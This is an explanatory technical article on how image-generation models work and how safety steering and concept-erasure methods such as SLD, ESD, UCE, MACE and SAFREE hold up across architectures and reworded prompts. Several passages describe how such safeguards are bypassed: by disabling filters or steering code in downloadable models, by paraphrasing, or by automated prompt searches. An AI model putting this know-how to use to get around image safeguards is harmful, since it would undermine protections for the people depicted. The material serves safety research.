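# How well safety steering in text-to-image models holds across model architectures and reworded prompts

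## How text-to-image models turn a prompt into a picture

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, or prompt. The well-known ones learned from huge numbers of captioned web images, which include many things developers do not want in the output, such as nudity, gore, a living painter's style, or a real person's face. Each of these is a concept, meaning anything a viewer could name in a picture. Concept suppression is any change to the model itself that aims to keep a chosen concept out of its pictures. Engineers can do this while the picture is forming, by shifting the model's guidance or internal activations (safety steering), or beforehand, by changing its weights (concept erasure).

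The usefulness of such a safeguard depends on whether it still works in a generator with a different architecture and when the request is reworded. Someone might paraphrase the request, disguise it, or run a program that searches for wording that gets past the safeguard.

Researchers usually report the answer to either question as an attack success rate, the share of test images in which a detector still finds the blocked concept. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), for example, measure the percentage of images from unsafe prompts that an automated classifier labels unsafe. The term "attack success rate" can mislead, because their prompts are plain requests with no attack in them. Two recent generators, Z-Image and Infinity, scored 33.91% and 31.74% on those prompts with no safeguard running.

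How well safety steering holds across model architectures and reworded prompts depends on how a model uses the prompt to generate an image, and this process differs a lot between models.

### One prompt through Stable Diffusion 1.4

Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model from 2022, can turn the prompt "a red bicycle leaning against a stone wall" into a picture. It follows the latent diffusion design from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). Its parts are a text encoder, a denoising network and an autoencoder (*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kim and Qi, 2025).

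First, a tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. It adds a start marker and an end marker, then pads the sequence to a fixed length of 77 positions. The text encoder turns each position into a vector of 768 numbers. The resulting 77 by 768 grid, usually written c, is all the denoising network receives from the prompt.

The autoencoder reduces computation by letting the model do all its generating on a latent, an array much smaller than the picture itself. Its encoder compresses a picture into a latent, and its decoder turns a latent back into a picture. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each has 786,432 numbers. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, its latent is 64 by 64 with four channels, or 16,384 numbers, which is 48 times fewer.

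Generation starts from a latent of pure random noise. At each step the denoising network estimates how much of the current latent is noise:

ε̂(zₜ, t, c)

Here zₜ is the noisy latent, t is the time step (how noisy the latent should be) and c is the grid of text vectors. To train the network, its developers added known noise ε to the latents of real pictures and adjusted the weights to reduce the squared error ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖². During generation, a fixed update rule repeatedly removes part of the estimated noise and returns the slightly cleaner latent to the network. Podell, English and colleagues (2023) used 50 steps for the comparison pictures in *SDXL*. The broad layout settles in the early steps, before the fine detail. After the last step, the decoder turns the latent into a picture of a bicycle in a single pass.

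### Guidance

A denoiser that simply follows this recipe tends to honour the prompt only loosely. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance. At each step the network runs twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt (∅), and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

ε̃ = ε̂(zₜ, t, ∅) + s · [ε̂(zₜ, t, c) − ε̂(zₜ, t, ∅)]

The number s is the guidance scale. Suppose that for one entry of the latent the network predicts 0.20 with the empty prompt and 0.30 with the bicycle prompt. At a scale of 1, the formula returns 0.30, the ordinary prediction. At a scale of 8, which Podell and colleagues used for those comparison pictures, it returns 0.20 + 8 × 0.10 = 1.00, so the prompt changes the prediction by eight times as much.

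One network can make both predictions because its developers sometimes blank out the text during training. In experiments for Stable Diffusion 3, which has three text encoders, Esser, Kulal and colleagues zeroed each encoder's output independently with a probability of 46.4% (*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, 2024). All three were therefore blank in about 10% of training steps (0.464³ ≈ 0.10), enough for the network to learn to make predictions without a prompt.

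The empty prompt in the formula is also a convenient place for a safeguard. Negative prompting, which *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes as a common technique, replaces the empty prompt with a description of the unwanted thing, so the same subtraction pushes the picture away from it. Some models, however, don't use an empty prompt. Black Forest Labs, the company behind the FLUX.1 family, distilled the guidance of a larger model into FLUX.1-dev, according to *NanoFLUX* (2026). The smaller network learned to output the already guided prediction in one run, so there is no second prediction to change unless someone adds a second run, which takes more computation.

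### Seven backbones

For judging safeguards, it is more useful to define a model's backbone as the whole architecture that turns a prompt into an image, including the text encoder, though papers often use the word for the denoising network alone. For example, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 have denoisers of nearly the same size (860 and 865 million parameters), but 1.4 uses OpenAI's CLIP as its text encoder, while 2.1 uses OpenCLIP, an open re-creation of CLIP. The two encoders turn the same words into different vectors, so a concept may lie in a different place in 2.1, which matters for any safeguard that depends on its location in 1.4.

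The first three models in the table below use a U-Net, a mainly convolutional network that shrinks the latent to a coarse grid and then enlarges it. The others use transformers, which split their input into tokens and process the whole sequence together. Two of these are outside the Stable Diffusion and FLUX lines. *Z-Image* (2025), by a team at Alibaba, presents a compact transformer that takes its text vectors from a general language model. *Infinity* (2024), from ByteDance, presents a generator that does not use diffusion.

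| Backbone | Image network | Text encoder | How text reaches the image | How the image forms | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | U-Net, 860 million parameters | CLIP ViT-L | Cross-attention | Diffusion | Podell and colleagues |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | U-Net, 865 million | OpenCLIP ViT-H | Cross-attention | Diffusion | Podell and colleagues |
| SDXL | U-Net, 2.6 billion | CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | Cross-attention, plus one whole-prompt vector | Diffusion | Podell and colleagues |
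| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Transformer, up to about 8 billion | CLIP ViT-L, OpenCLIP ViT-bigG and T5-XXL | Joint attention, plus one whole-prompt vector | Rectified flow | Esser and colleagues (for version 3) |
| FLUX.1 | Transformer, 12 billion | T5-XXL, with CLIP ViT-L for the whole-prompt vector only | Joint attention, plus one whole-prompt vector | Rectified flow | *NanoFLUX* |
| Z-Image | Single-stream transformer, 6 billion | Qwen3-4B | Joint attention | Rectified flow | *Z-Image* |
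| Infinity | Autoregressive transformer, 2 billion | Flan-T5 | Cross-attention | Prediction from coarse to fine | *Infinity* |

Stable Diffusion 3.5 kept the text encoders of Stable Diffusion 3. *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025) lists three text encoders for both the medium and large 3.5 models. Moving a safeguard from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 2.1 is a modest test of whether it transfers, while moving it from 1.4 to FLUX.1 changes nearly everything around it. If the safeguard fails on FLUX.1, it is impossible to tell from the failure alone which change caused it.

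### Cross-attention and joint attention

In Stable Diffusion 1.4 the text enters the denoiser through layers of cross-attention. Each position in the latent produces a vector called a query. Each token of the prompt produces a key and a value. The network compares queries with keys and mixes the values accordingly:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

The queries Q come from the latent, the keys K and values V come from the text vectors c, and d is the length of a query. In the region where the bicycle is taking shape, queries match the key for "bicycle" well, so that region takes in mostly the value for "bicycle". The picture changes in response to the text, while c stays the same in every layer and at every step. The prompt affects the picture only through two learned matrices in each of these layers, one for keys and one for values. That makes these matrices an obvious target for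 suppression, and Kim and Qi describe a class of methods that work mainly by rewriting them.

Esser and colleagues thought this one-way arrangement "not ideal" and replaced it with joint attention. Their design uses separate weights for text and image tokens but joins them into one sequence for the attention step, so every token can draw on every other. Li and colleagues count 4,096 image tokens and 154 or 333 text tokens in Stable Diffusion 3.5 for a picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels. In a comparison on 12 million captioned images, the joint design had lower prediction error, better image quality and a closer match to the prompt than a transformer with cross-attention.

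One consequence for safeguards is that the text vectors no longer stay fixed. Each transformer block updates them, partly in response to the image so far. Halfway through the network, the representation of "bicycle" depends on both the prompt and the image, and no single pair of matrices is the only route by which the words affect the image.

According to *ReFlex* (2025), the first 19 blocks of FLUX.1 are double-stream blocks, which have separate weights for text and image as in Stable Diffusion 3, and the remaining 38 are single-stream blocks, which use the same weights for both. *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025) notes that nobody has documented the reasons for this mixture. In Z-Image, each kind of token passes through two small preparatory blocks, and after that all tokens pass through shared weights. Editing the weights of a single-stream block to change how the model handles a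 word also changes how it handles the picture.

The prompt can also reach the image model through a single "pooled" vector, which CLIP produces for the whole prompt alongside its one vector per token. In FLUX.1, this pooled vector and the time step set the scale, shift and gate values that regulate each double-stream block, as *DifFRACT* (2026) diagrams. FLUX.1 uses CLIP for nothing else, since the text tokens in joint attention all come from T5. A CLIP encoder modified for safety would therefore affect the whole prompt in Stable Diffusion 1.4 but only a coarse summary of it in FLUX.1.

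### Word-level and sentence-level text vectors

CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions to place each caption's vector near the vector of its matching image. Google's T5 learned from text alone to turn one piece of text into another. According to *oboro* (2025), models that have both usually use CLIP to determine what to draw and T5 to handle syntax, spatial relations and spelling. The T5-XXL encoder has about 5 billion parameters, compared with about 120 million for the CLIP encoder in FLUX.1.

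Li and colleagues argue that older models represent a concept in the vectors of particular words, whereas T5 produces vectors that depend on the context of the whole sentence. This is the difference that matters most for suppression. Some safeguards rely on the older arrangement because they find the direction in vector space that separates a forbidden word from permitted ones and remove it. If the meaning has spread across the sentence, removing one word's share leaves the rest in place.

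The contrast is one of degree, because CLIP's text encoder is also a transformer and its vector for a word already reflects the words before it. Still, *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* found a visible difference when it mapped each token's attention in Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5. CLIP tokens concentrated on specific regions, while T5 tokens spread out, so that the attention for "blue sky" could extend to a stretch of ocean that was also blue.

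Esser and colleagues trained the network to run with any subset of its encoders, so they could test T5's contribution by zeroing its vectors and asking people to compare the results with those of the full model. The version without T5 won 50% of comparisons on looks and 46% on faithfulness to the prompt, but only 38% on rendering written words. For most ordinary prompts, then, the two CLIP encoders are enough to get a subject into the picture. If a safeguard in Stable Diffusion 3 acts only on T5, the blocked concept can still reach the image through CLIP.

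Z-Image replaces both encoders with Qwen3-4B, a small general language model that handles Chinese and English. Its developers also trained it to work with a "prompt enhancer", a model that rewrites and expands the user's request before generation begins. So prompts in at least two languages can lead to the same picture, and the encoder may receive text that differs from what the user typed.

### Noise prediction and rectified flow

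The denoiser in the bicycle example predicts noise. Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 and Z-Image instead use rectified flow, which joins each picture to its noise by a straight line:

zₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε

Here x₀ is the clean latent, ε is the noise, and t runs from 0 (picture) to 1 (noise), although some papers reverse this. The network predicts the velocity v = ε − x₀, which is the direction and length of the line from the picture to the noise. For example, if one entry of the latent has x₀ = 2 and ε = −1, its velocity is −3. Going back from t = 1 to t = 0 subtracts the velocity from the noise value, which gives −1 − (−3) = 2, the value in the clean latent. One step would be enough if the prediction were perfect, but real networks need more because many different pictures are compatible with the same noise and the first prediction is an average over them.

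Older diffusion models also mix picture and noise, but with weights whose squares add up to one, so the path curves and the sampler must take shorter steps to follow it. A straight path alone did not guarantee better pictures. Esser and colleagues trained 61 variants on each of two datasets and ranked them, with 1 as the best possible score. Plain rectified flow averaged 5.67, worse than the 2.88 of noise prediction with the schedule from latent diffusion. Rectified flow did better than noise prediction, averaging 1.54, only when they concentrated training on the middle of the path.

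This is the easiest difference between old and new backbones to bridge. The noise can be calculated from zₜ and the velocity, ε = zₜ + (1 − t)v, so a formula that corrects one prediction can in principle correct the other. (Many researchers still call rectified-flow models diffusion models; *ConceptAttention* (2025) says it does so for convenience.) The number of steps is a more practical obstacle. FLUX.1-schnell, a sped-up version of FLUX.1-dev, generates a picture in four steps. Z-Image-Turbo runs its network eight times, compared with about a hundred for the full Z-Image. A steering method that makes small corrections over 50 steps has far fewer steps to work with in such a model, so each correction has to be larger.

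Infinity has neither noise nor velocity. It starts with a very coarse map of the image and predicts a series of finer corrections, each conditioned on the earlier ones and on the text:

p(R₁, …, R_K) = p(R₁ | text) · p(R₂ | R₁, text) · … · p(R_K | R₁, …, R_K₋₁, text)

Each R is a map of corrections at one resolution, which the network predicts as a set of yes-or-no choices, one for each bit. The vectors from Flan-T5, a relative of T5, enter through cross-attention in every block and also form the first input. Guidance is still used, but it adjusts the scores for those choices. Safeguards that adjust a noise estimate don't work here because the network doesn't produce one, but safeguards that shift activations inside the network can still be used. Chrabąszcz and colleagues steered both Infinity and Z-Image this way. They had to steer only the second half of each network, because steering the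 early layers ruined the pictures.

### Hosted models and downloadable weights

How well a safeguard holds also depends on who controls the computer the model runs on. A hosted model runs on computers its owner controls, and users who send a prompt see only the picture or refusal that comes back. The owner can check prompts before the model runs and pictures before users see them, limit the number of attempts, close accounts, and change the safeguard without telling anyone.

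When a model's weights can be downloaded, an attacker can read every activation, calculate how a tiny change in the text vectors would alter the picture, try as many prompts as the hardware allows, and retrain the model. *Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong* (2026), a study of image-generation workflows, notes that the transformer, the text encoders and the autoencoder of FLUX.1-schnell are separate files. A safeguard built into one file works only when the user loads that file. Steering is even easier to avoid, because it is extra code that runs alongside the model and a user can leave it out, whereas erasure is built into the weights.

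Kim and Qi sort attacks by whether the attacker has access to the diffusion model, and they call such access rare in real-world scenarios. That is fair for hosted services but not for the models in this literature, because all seven backbones in the table have public weights. Researchers work on open models because steering and erasure require access to a model's internals. At the end of 2025, *Z-Image* named two closed systems, Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.0, among those that dominated high-performance image generation. An outsider testing a closed system measures all of its filters and safeguards together and cannot tell which of them stopped a picture.

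Hosting a model does not hide everything about it. Kim and Qi describe attacks that use a public text encoder as a stand-in, without using the target's diffusion model. The stand-in is more likely to resemble the target's encoder than the variety of backbones suggests, because four of the seven backbones include the same CLIP ViT-L encoder.

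## Ways to stop a model from depicting a concept

A developer can interfere with the path from prompt to picture at five places.

| Where the method acts | What changes | When | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The user's words | Before generation | Rewriting by a language model |
| Text vectors | The text encoder's output | During generation | SAFREE |
| Guidance | The noise estimate at each step | During generation | Negative prompts, Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) |
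| Activations | The vectors that pass between layers | During generation | Activation addition |
| Weights | The network itself | Once, beforehand | Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), Unified Concept Editing (UCE), MACE |

Kim and Qi call all of these methods concept erasure, including those that don't change the weights. Each method relies on a different part of the backbone and on a different assumption about how people will word their requests.

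### Filters and rewritten prompts

A filter checks the prompt or the finished picture and either allows or blocks it, without changing the generator. The first release of Stable Diffusion included such a filter, an image classifier that withheld any picture it flagged. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) points out that users could easily switch the filter off because the code and weights were public.

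Prompt filters can miss requests that look harmless but produce inappropriate pictures. For *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022), Schramowski, Brack and colleagues searched an online gallery for pictures matching 26 unsafe terms and collected their prompts. The set of 4,703 prompts, called I2P (inappropriate image prompts), is still a standard test. An automated scorer rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, and a list of forbidden words would also have caught few of them, yet 39% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from them were inappropriate.

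Suppression is meant to give the user a harmless picture instead of a refusal. When Schramowski and colleagues applied SLD to prompts that would have produced nudity, a medium setting tended to add a bikini and stronger settings added more clothing, such as a dress.

Prompt rewriting is a borderline case because it leaves the generator unchanged but still gives the user a picture. ORES, one of the methods in Kim and Qi's survey, uses a language model to replace restricted terms with safe alternatives before generation starts. This works with any generator, provided the language model correctly identifies what the user is asking for.

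### Negative prompts

With a negative prompt n in place of the empty prompt, the guidance formula becomes:

ε̃ = ε̂(zₜ, t, n) + s · [ε̂(zₜ, t, c) − ε̂(zₜ, t, n)]

In the earlier guidance example, one entry of the latent had a prediction of 0.20 with the empty prompt and 0.30 with the user's prompt, which gave 1.00 at a guidance scale of 8. If the negative prompt replaces the empty prompt and its prediction is 0.35, the result is 0.35 + 8 × (0.30 − 0.35) = −0.05, which removes the strong push towards the user's prompt. But the replacement affects every entry, including those unrelated to the unwanted concept. In another entry with the same two original predictions, a negative-prompt prediction of 0.10 changes the result from 1.00 to 0.10 + 8 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 1.70, so that part of the picture changes too.

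Schramowski and colleagues used a list of 20 unwanted terms, including "hate" and "cruelty", as a negative prompt on I2P. This reduced the share of inappropriate pictures from 39% to 18% without extra computation. They objected that the pictures always differed a great deal from the ones the user would otherwise have got, and that users could no longer use negative prompts for their own purposes.

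Negative prompting requires running the backbone twice per denoising step, which FLUX.1-dev normally does not do. It is less sensitive to wording than a list of banned words because it compares two predictions about the picture. A paraphrase gets past the method only if it produces a prediction that the negative prompt doesn't counteract.

### Safe Latent Diffusion

SLD keeps the empty prompt and adds a third prediction, for a description S of everything unsafe. Leaving out zₜ and t, which are the same throughout, the formula is:

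ε̃ = ε̂(∅) + s · [ε̂(c) − ε̂(∅) − γ]

γ = μ · [ε̂(S) − ε̂(∅)]

The safety term γ pushes away from the unsafe description, and μ decides how hard to push at each entry of the latent:

μ = min(1, s_S · |ε̂(c) − ε̂(S)|) where ε̂(c) − ε̂(S) < λ, and μ = 0 elsewhere

Here s_S is the safety scale and λ is a threshold. (The published formula has a maximum instead of a minimum, but the accompanying text describes a cap at 1.) The medium setting uses λ = 0.01 and s_S = 1,000. In the same entry as before, the predictions are 0.20 for the empty prompt and 0.30 for the user's. If the unsafe description gives 0.32, the user's prediction minus the unsafe one is −0.02, which is below the threshold, so the correction applies. Multiplying the absolute difference by the scale gives 20, which the cap reduces to 1. Then γ = 0.32 − 0.20 = 0.12, and the guided value is 0.20 + 8 × (0.10 − 0.12) = 0.04 instead of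 1.00. If the unsafe description gives 0.05 at another entry with the same two predictions, the difference is 0.25, so μ is zero and the value stays at 1.00. Correcting only the entries below the threshold is the main advance on negative prompting.

Two further adjustments protect the layout. The medium setting applies no correction for the first ten steps, so the composition can form. A momentum term accumulates during those steps, and it strengthens corrections that keep pointing the same way. The strongest setting, Max, has no delay and a threshold of 1, which lets nearly every entry through. Schramowski and colleagues found that Max often behaves much like a negative prompt.

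Max reduced the share of inappropriate pictures on I2P to 9%. The classifiers wrongly flag harmless pictures at about the same rate, so the true share may be lower.

SLD requires a third run of the network at every step. The recommended delay before it starts steering is 5 to 20 steps, but FLUX.1-schnell takes only four steps in total. SLD can only steer away from unsafe concepts that the model has learned, so Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all unsafe material from the training data. When prompts are reworded, SLD relies on the same comparison of predictions as a negative prompt does.

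### Activation addition

Activation addition shifts the vectors inside the network. Chrabąszcz and colleagues, who credit the method to Rimsky and colleagues (2024), tested it on Z-Image and Infinity. The developer runs the model on a set of unsafe prompts and a set of safe ones, records the activations at a chosen layer, and averages each group. The steering vector is the difference between the averages:

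v = μ_safe − μ_unsafe

During generation, the method adds a multiple of this vector to each activation z:

z′ = z + αv

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose three unsafe prompts give the activations (4, 1), (6, 1) and (5, 4), which average (5, 2). Three safe prompts give (1, 2), (3, 2) and (2, 5), which average (2, 3). The steering vector is (2, 3) − (5, 2) = (−3, 1). At α = 1, a new unsafe request with activation (5, 3) moves to (2, 4), which is among the safe points. At α = 0.5, it moves only about halfway, to (3.5, 3.5).

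Steering also moves a harmless request from (2, 3) to (−1, 4), outside the region where the safe prompts lie. Later layers then receive an activation unlike those they normally process, which can lower the image quality. The usual remedy is a gate, a rule that switches steering on only when the activations look unsafe.

The method also fails if the unsafe and safe activations have the same average, even when the two groups are easy to tell apart. Suppose the unsafe activations are (−3, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (3, 0), and the safe ones are (0, −3), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (0, 3). The unsafe group lies along the horizontal axis and the safe group along the vertical axis, but both average (0, 0). The steering vector is therefore (0, 0), and no value of α changes the activations.

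Chrabąszcz and colleagues simulated this situation with a horizontal and a vertical oval that shared a centre. Activation addition left the unsafe oval where it was. Linear activation transport, which can stretch or shrink each axis but cannot rotate, squashed it into a strip. A small neural network learned to map one oval onto the other, which is the idea behind their method, Conditioned Activation Transport.

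The averages did differ usefully in the two real models, Z-Image and Infinity. The researchers used a language model to write 2,300 pairs of similar prompts, one safe and one unsafe, and kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. Without a gate, activation addition cut the share of unsafe pictures from 33.91% to 10.87% on Z-Image and from 31.74% to 12.17% on Infinity. The CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their captions, fell by only 0.01 on harmless prompts in each model.

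Activation addition requires little more than access to the backbone's activations, so it works even on a generator as unusual as Infinity. However, each vector is specific to one layer of one model, so a new model needs a new vector. The method also depends on a reworded request shifting the activations in much the same direction as the prompts used to compute the averages. Chrabąszcz and colleagues warn that users may bypass steering with unfamiliar prompts or prompts adapted to the safeguard.

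### Projecting text vectors away from a concept

SAFREE acts earlier, on the vectors that leave the text encoder. Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, start with a list of phrases that describe the unwanted concept and put their vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix C. Every combination of these columns belongs to the unsafe subspace. The matrix

P_C = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ

extracts the part of any vector that lies in this subspace, so (I − P_C) removes that part and keeps the rest.

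SAFREE then decides which tokens of the prompt to change. It leaves out one token at a time, averages the vectors of the remaining tokens, and measures how far this average is from the unsafe subspace. If leaving out a token gives an unusually large distance, that token probably carries the concept. SAFREE flags it if the distance is more than 1% above the mean distance for the other tokens.

Suppose the unsafe subspace is the horizontal axis and a three-token prompt has the vectors (3, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 3). Without the first token, the average is (0, 2.5), which is 2.5 from the axis. Without the second it is (1.5, 2), at a distance of 2, and without the third it is (1.5, 1.5), at a distance of 1.5. SAFREE flags only the first token, because the first distance is well above 1.75, the mean of the other two. Removing the horizontal part of the flagged vector turns (3, 1) into (0, 1).

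A second projection then keeps the new vector within the space spanned by the prompt's own averages, because a vector unlike anything in the prompt could spoil the picture:

p_proj = P_I (I − P_C) p

P_I is built like P_C, but from the averages with one token left out. SAFREE uses the altered vectors for only some of the denoising steps, and the number depends on how much the projection changed the prompt:

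t′ = 10 · sigmoid(1 − cos(p, p_proj))

The number of steps is 5 if the direction stays the same and 7 if the new vectors are at right angles to the old ones. A separate component weakens latent features linked to the flagged tokens.

The main reason to work on text vectors is that every prompt has to pass through them. Yoon and colleagues note that even the unreadable strings produced by automated attacks are mapped into the same vector space as ordinary prompts. The method still depends on two assumptions: that the listed phrases cover the concept, and that particular tokens carry the offending meaning. The second is less likely to hold for an encoder such as T5, which spreads meaning across a sentence. Changing the encoder also requires a new subspace, but no change to the denoising network.

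### Erased Stable Diffusion

The remaining methods change the model's weights, so users cannot simply leave them out as they can with steering. The best known are ESD and UCE, both from 2023, and MACE, from 2024.

ESD teaches a model to do permanently what a negative prompt does temporarily. It needs only the name of the concept, c, and two copies of the model. One copy stays frozen while the other learns. At each training step, the learning copy generates a partly denoised picture of the concept. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in it twice, once with the concept's name and once with the empty prompt, and the training target combines the two:

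target = ε̂_frozen(∅) − η · [ε̂_frozen(c) − ε̂_frozen(∅)]

The learning copy adjusts its weights so that its prediction for c approaches this target. The number η sets how far the target moves away from the concept. If the original model predicts 0.20 for the empty prompt and 0.30 for the concept, η = 1 gives a target of 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. Ordinary guidance then amplifies the effect. If the empty-prompt prediction stays at 0.20, a request for the concept at a guidance scale of 8 yields 0.20 + 8 × (0.10 − 0.20) = −0.60, compared with 1.00 from the original model.

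The developer has to choose which weights to train. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, so its effect depends on the words of the prompt. This suits concepts people ask for by name, such as an artist's style. ESD-u trains all the other layers of the U-Net and removes the concept more or less regardless of the prompt, so it suits nudity, which often appears in pictures from prompts that don't mention it. On I2P, a detector found exposed body parts in 796 pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 134 after ESD-u. Stable Diffusion 2.0 still produced 417, although its developers had filtered explicit images out of the training data and used 150,000 GPU-hours to train it.

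In a study of artistic style, 13 people rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that a picture was by a given artist. Pictures from the unprotected model averaged 3.21. The average fell to 2.22 with a negative prompt, 2.00 with SLD and 1.12 with ESD-x.

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues also tested a harmless paraphrase. They used ESD-x to erase five descriptions of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Famous Tower in Paris", one at a time, and then asked for the tower by name. It appeared in 79 of 100 pictures from the original model and in an average of 38 of 100 from the edited models. As they argue, this is evidence that the method responds to meaning and not just to particular words, but the tower still appeared about half as often as before.

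ESD's basic method requires little from the backbone except predictions with and without a prompt. Choosing between ESD-x and ESD-u also requires the layers that handle text to be separate from the rest, which they are not in a joint-attention model such as FLUX.1.

### Unified Concept Editing

UCE does without training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, calculate new key and value matrices for the cross-attention layers directly, in under a minute. Let W₀ be one of the original matrices, E the set of concepts to erase and P the set to preserve. Each erased concept cᵢ gets a harmless substitute cᵢ*, for example "art" for a particular artist or the empty prompt for nudity. The new matrix W should send each erased concept to its substitute's output and leave the preserved ones where they were, so it minimises:

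Σ_E ‖W cᵢ − W₀ cᵢ*‖² + Σ_P ‖W cⱼ − W₀ cⱼ‖²

This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution:

W = (Σ_E W₀ cᵢ* cᵢᵀ + Σ_P W₀ cⱼ cⱼᵀ) · (Σ_E cᵢ cᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼ cⱼᵀ)⁻¹

A one-row matrix, W₀ = [5, 2], shows how this works and how it can go wrong. The edit should change the output for the concept to erase, (1, 0), from 5 to its substitute's output of 1, and keep the output for the concept to preserve, (1, 1), at 7. Only the row [1, 6] does both exactly. But it also changes the output for a third concept, (0, 1), from 2 to 6, so the edit can alter concepts that the developer didn't think to list.

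In practice, the side effects can be small. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues used UCE to erase ten kinds of object, one at a time and without listing any concepts to preserve, then used a classifier to check which objects the model could still draw. Accuracy on the erased object fell from 78.2% to 2.6% on average, while accuracy on the other nine rose slightly, to 79.8%. With ESD-u, another erasure method, accuracy was 12.6% on the erased object and 63.2% on the others. ESD-u had particular trouble with churches, where it tended to remove the crosses but leave the building. It did better than UCE on nudity, reducing it by 64% compared with 49%.

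UCE assumes that text enters the model through linear cross-attention matrices, but it doesn't require a diffusion model. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes it as applicable to any architecture with such matrices. That would include Infinity, but UCE would need changes to work with the joint attention of FLUX.1. UCE also assumes that a request will produce text vectors close to those of the listed names, but two phrases that mean the same thing to a reader may not produce similar vectors.

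### MACE

The text encoder also mixes information about a word into the other vectors in the sequence. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the vector for "puppy" in a prompt with the vector of the end marker, and the model still drew a puppy. An edit aimed only at the word "puppy" therefore leaves enough information in the other vectors for the model to draw one.

The first of MACE's three stages is a least-squares edit like UCE's, but it targets the words surrounding the concept. In a prompt about an airplane, for example, it gives the other words the keys and values they would have had if "sky" had replaced "airplane".

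The second stage deals with the target phrase. The model generates eight pictures of the concept, and a segmentation program marks the region M where it appears. Training then reduces the attention A from this region to the phrase by minimising the sum of ‖A ⊙ M‖² over the phrase's tokens and the layers. It adjusts only a LoRA module, a product of two thin matrices added to the original matrices, which stay fixed. Training focuses on the later denoising steps, after a vague outline that could be anyone has become a particular person. Focusing on the early steps to erase the actor Paul Walker could also damage the model's pictures of other people named Paul.

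Each concept gets its own module. The third stage combines the modules with one more least-squares calculation, because averaging them makes them interfere with one another. Lu and colleagues erased up to 100 concepts this way. They judge erasure by whether it blocks the target phrase (efficacy), blocks synonyms (generality) and leaves unrelated concepts alone (specificity). They say MACE needs no list of synonyms.

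Of the three weight-editing methods, MACE depends on the most features of the backbone. It requires cross-attention, attention maps that show where a word takes effect, and a sequence of denoising steps. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* rules it out for autoregressive models because they lack these denoising steps.

### Old methods as baselines

The field began with these methods, and most early experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4. Researchers now use them mainly as baselines for new methods. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with SLD, ESD, UCE and MACE, among others. *Empty SPACE* (2026) builds on UCE's formula but produces sparse matrices, in which many entries are zero.

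A baseline may differ from the original method it is named after. ESD originally used 1,000 training updates, but *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) runs ESD-x for 200 updates per step at ten times the learning rate. Newer backbones require larger changes. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) includes a version of ESD's loss for models that predict velocity, and *Mosaic* (2026) applies MACE's combining rule to the weights of a transformer, although MACE was designed for a U-Net. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) also uses ESD as a baseline for rectified-flow models. An adapted baseline may do badly because of the original idea or because of the adaptation, which is usually made by researchers with a rival method to promote.

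### Stronger suppression and worse pictures

Almost every method has a strength setting, and raising it removes more of the concept but makes other pictures worse. The table lists the published figures for SLD and ESD-u on Stable Diffusion 1.4. FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares generated pictures with real photographs, and a lower score means a closer match.

| Method and setting | Effect on the unwanted concept | Effect on harmless pictures |
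|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 39% of I2P pictures inappropriate | FID 14.43 |
| SLD, Weak | 29% | FID 15.81 |
| SLD, Medium | 19% | FID 16.90 |
| SLD, Strong | 13% | FID 18.28 |
| SLD, Max | 9% | FID 18.76 |
| ESD-u, η = 1 | 83% of nudity removed | Object accuracy down 7% |
| ESD-u, η = 3 | 88% removed | Down 14% |
| ESD-u, η = 10 | 92% removed | Down 34% |

As η increases, ESD-u loses much more object accuracy for each further point of nudity it removes. Raising η from 1 to 3 lowers nudity by another 5 points and object accuracy by 7. Raising it from 3 to 10 lowers nudity by only 4 more points and object accuracy by 20.

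How much SLD harms image quality is less certain. In a user study, people judged the SLD picture at least as good as the original more than 60% of the time at every setting, which suggests that FID exaggerates the harm. But Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues measured an FID of 25.29 for SLD's Max setting, far worse than the 18.76 SLD's inventors reported.

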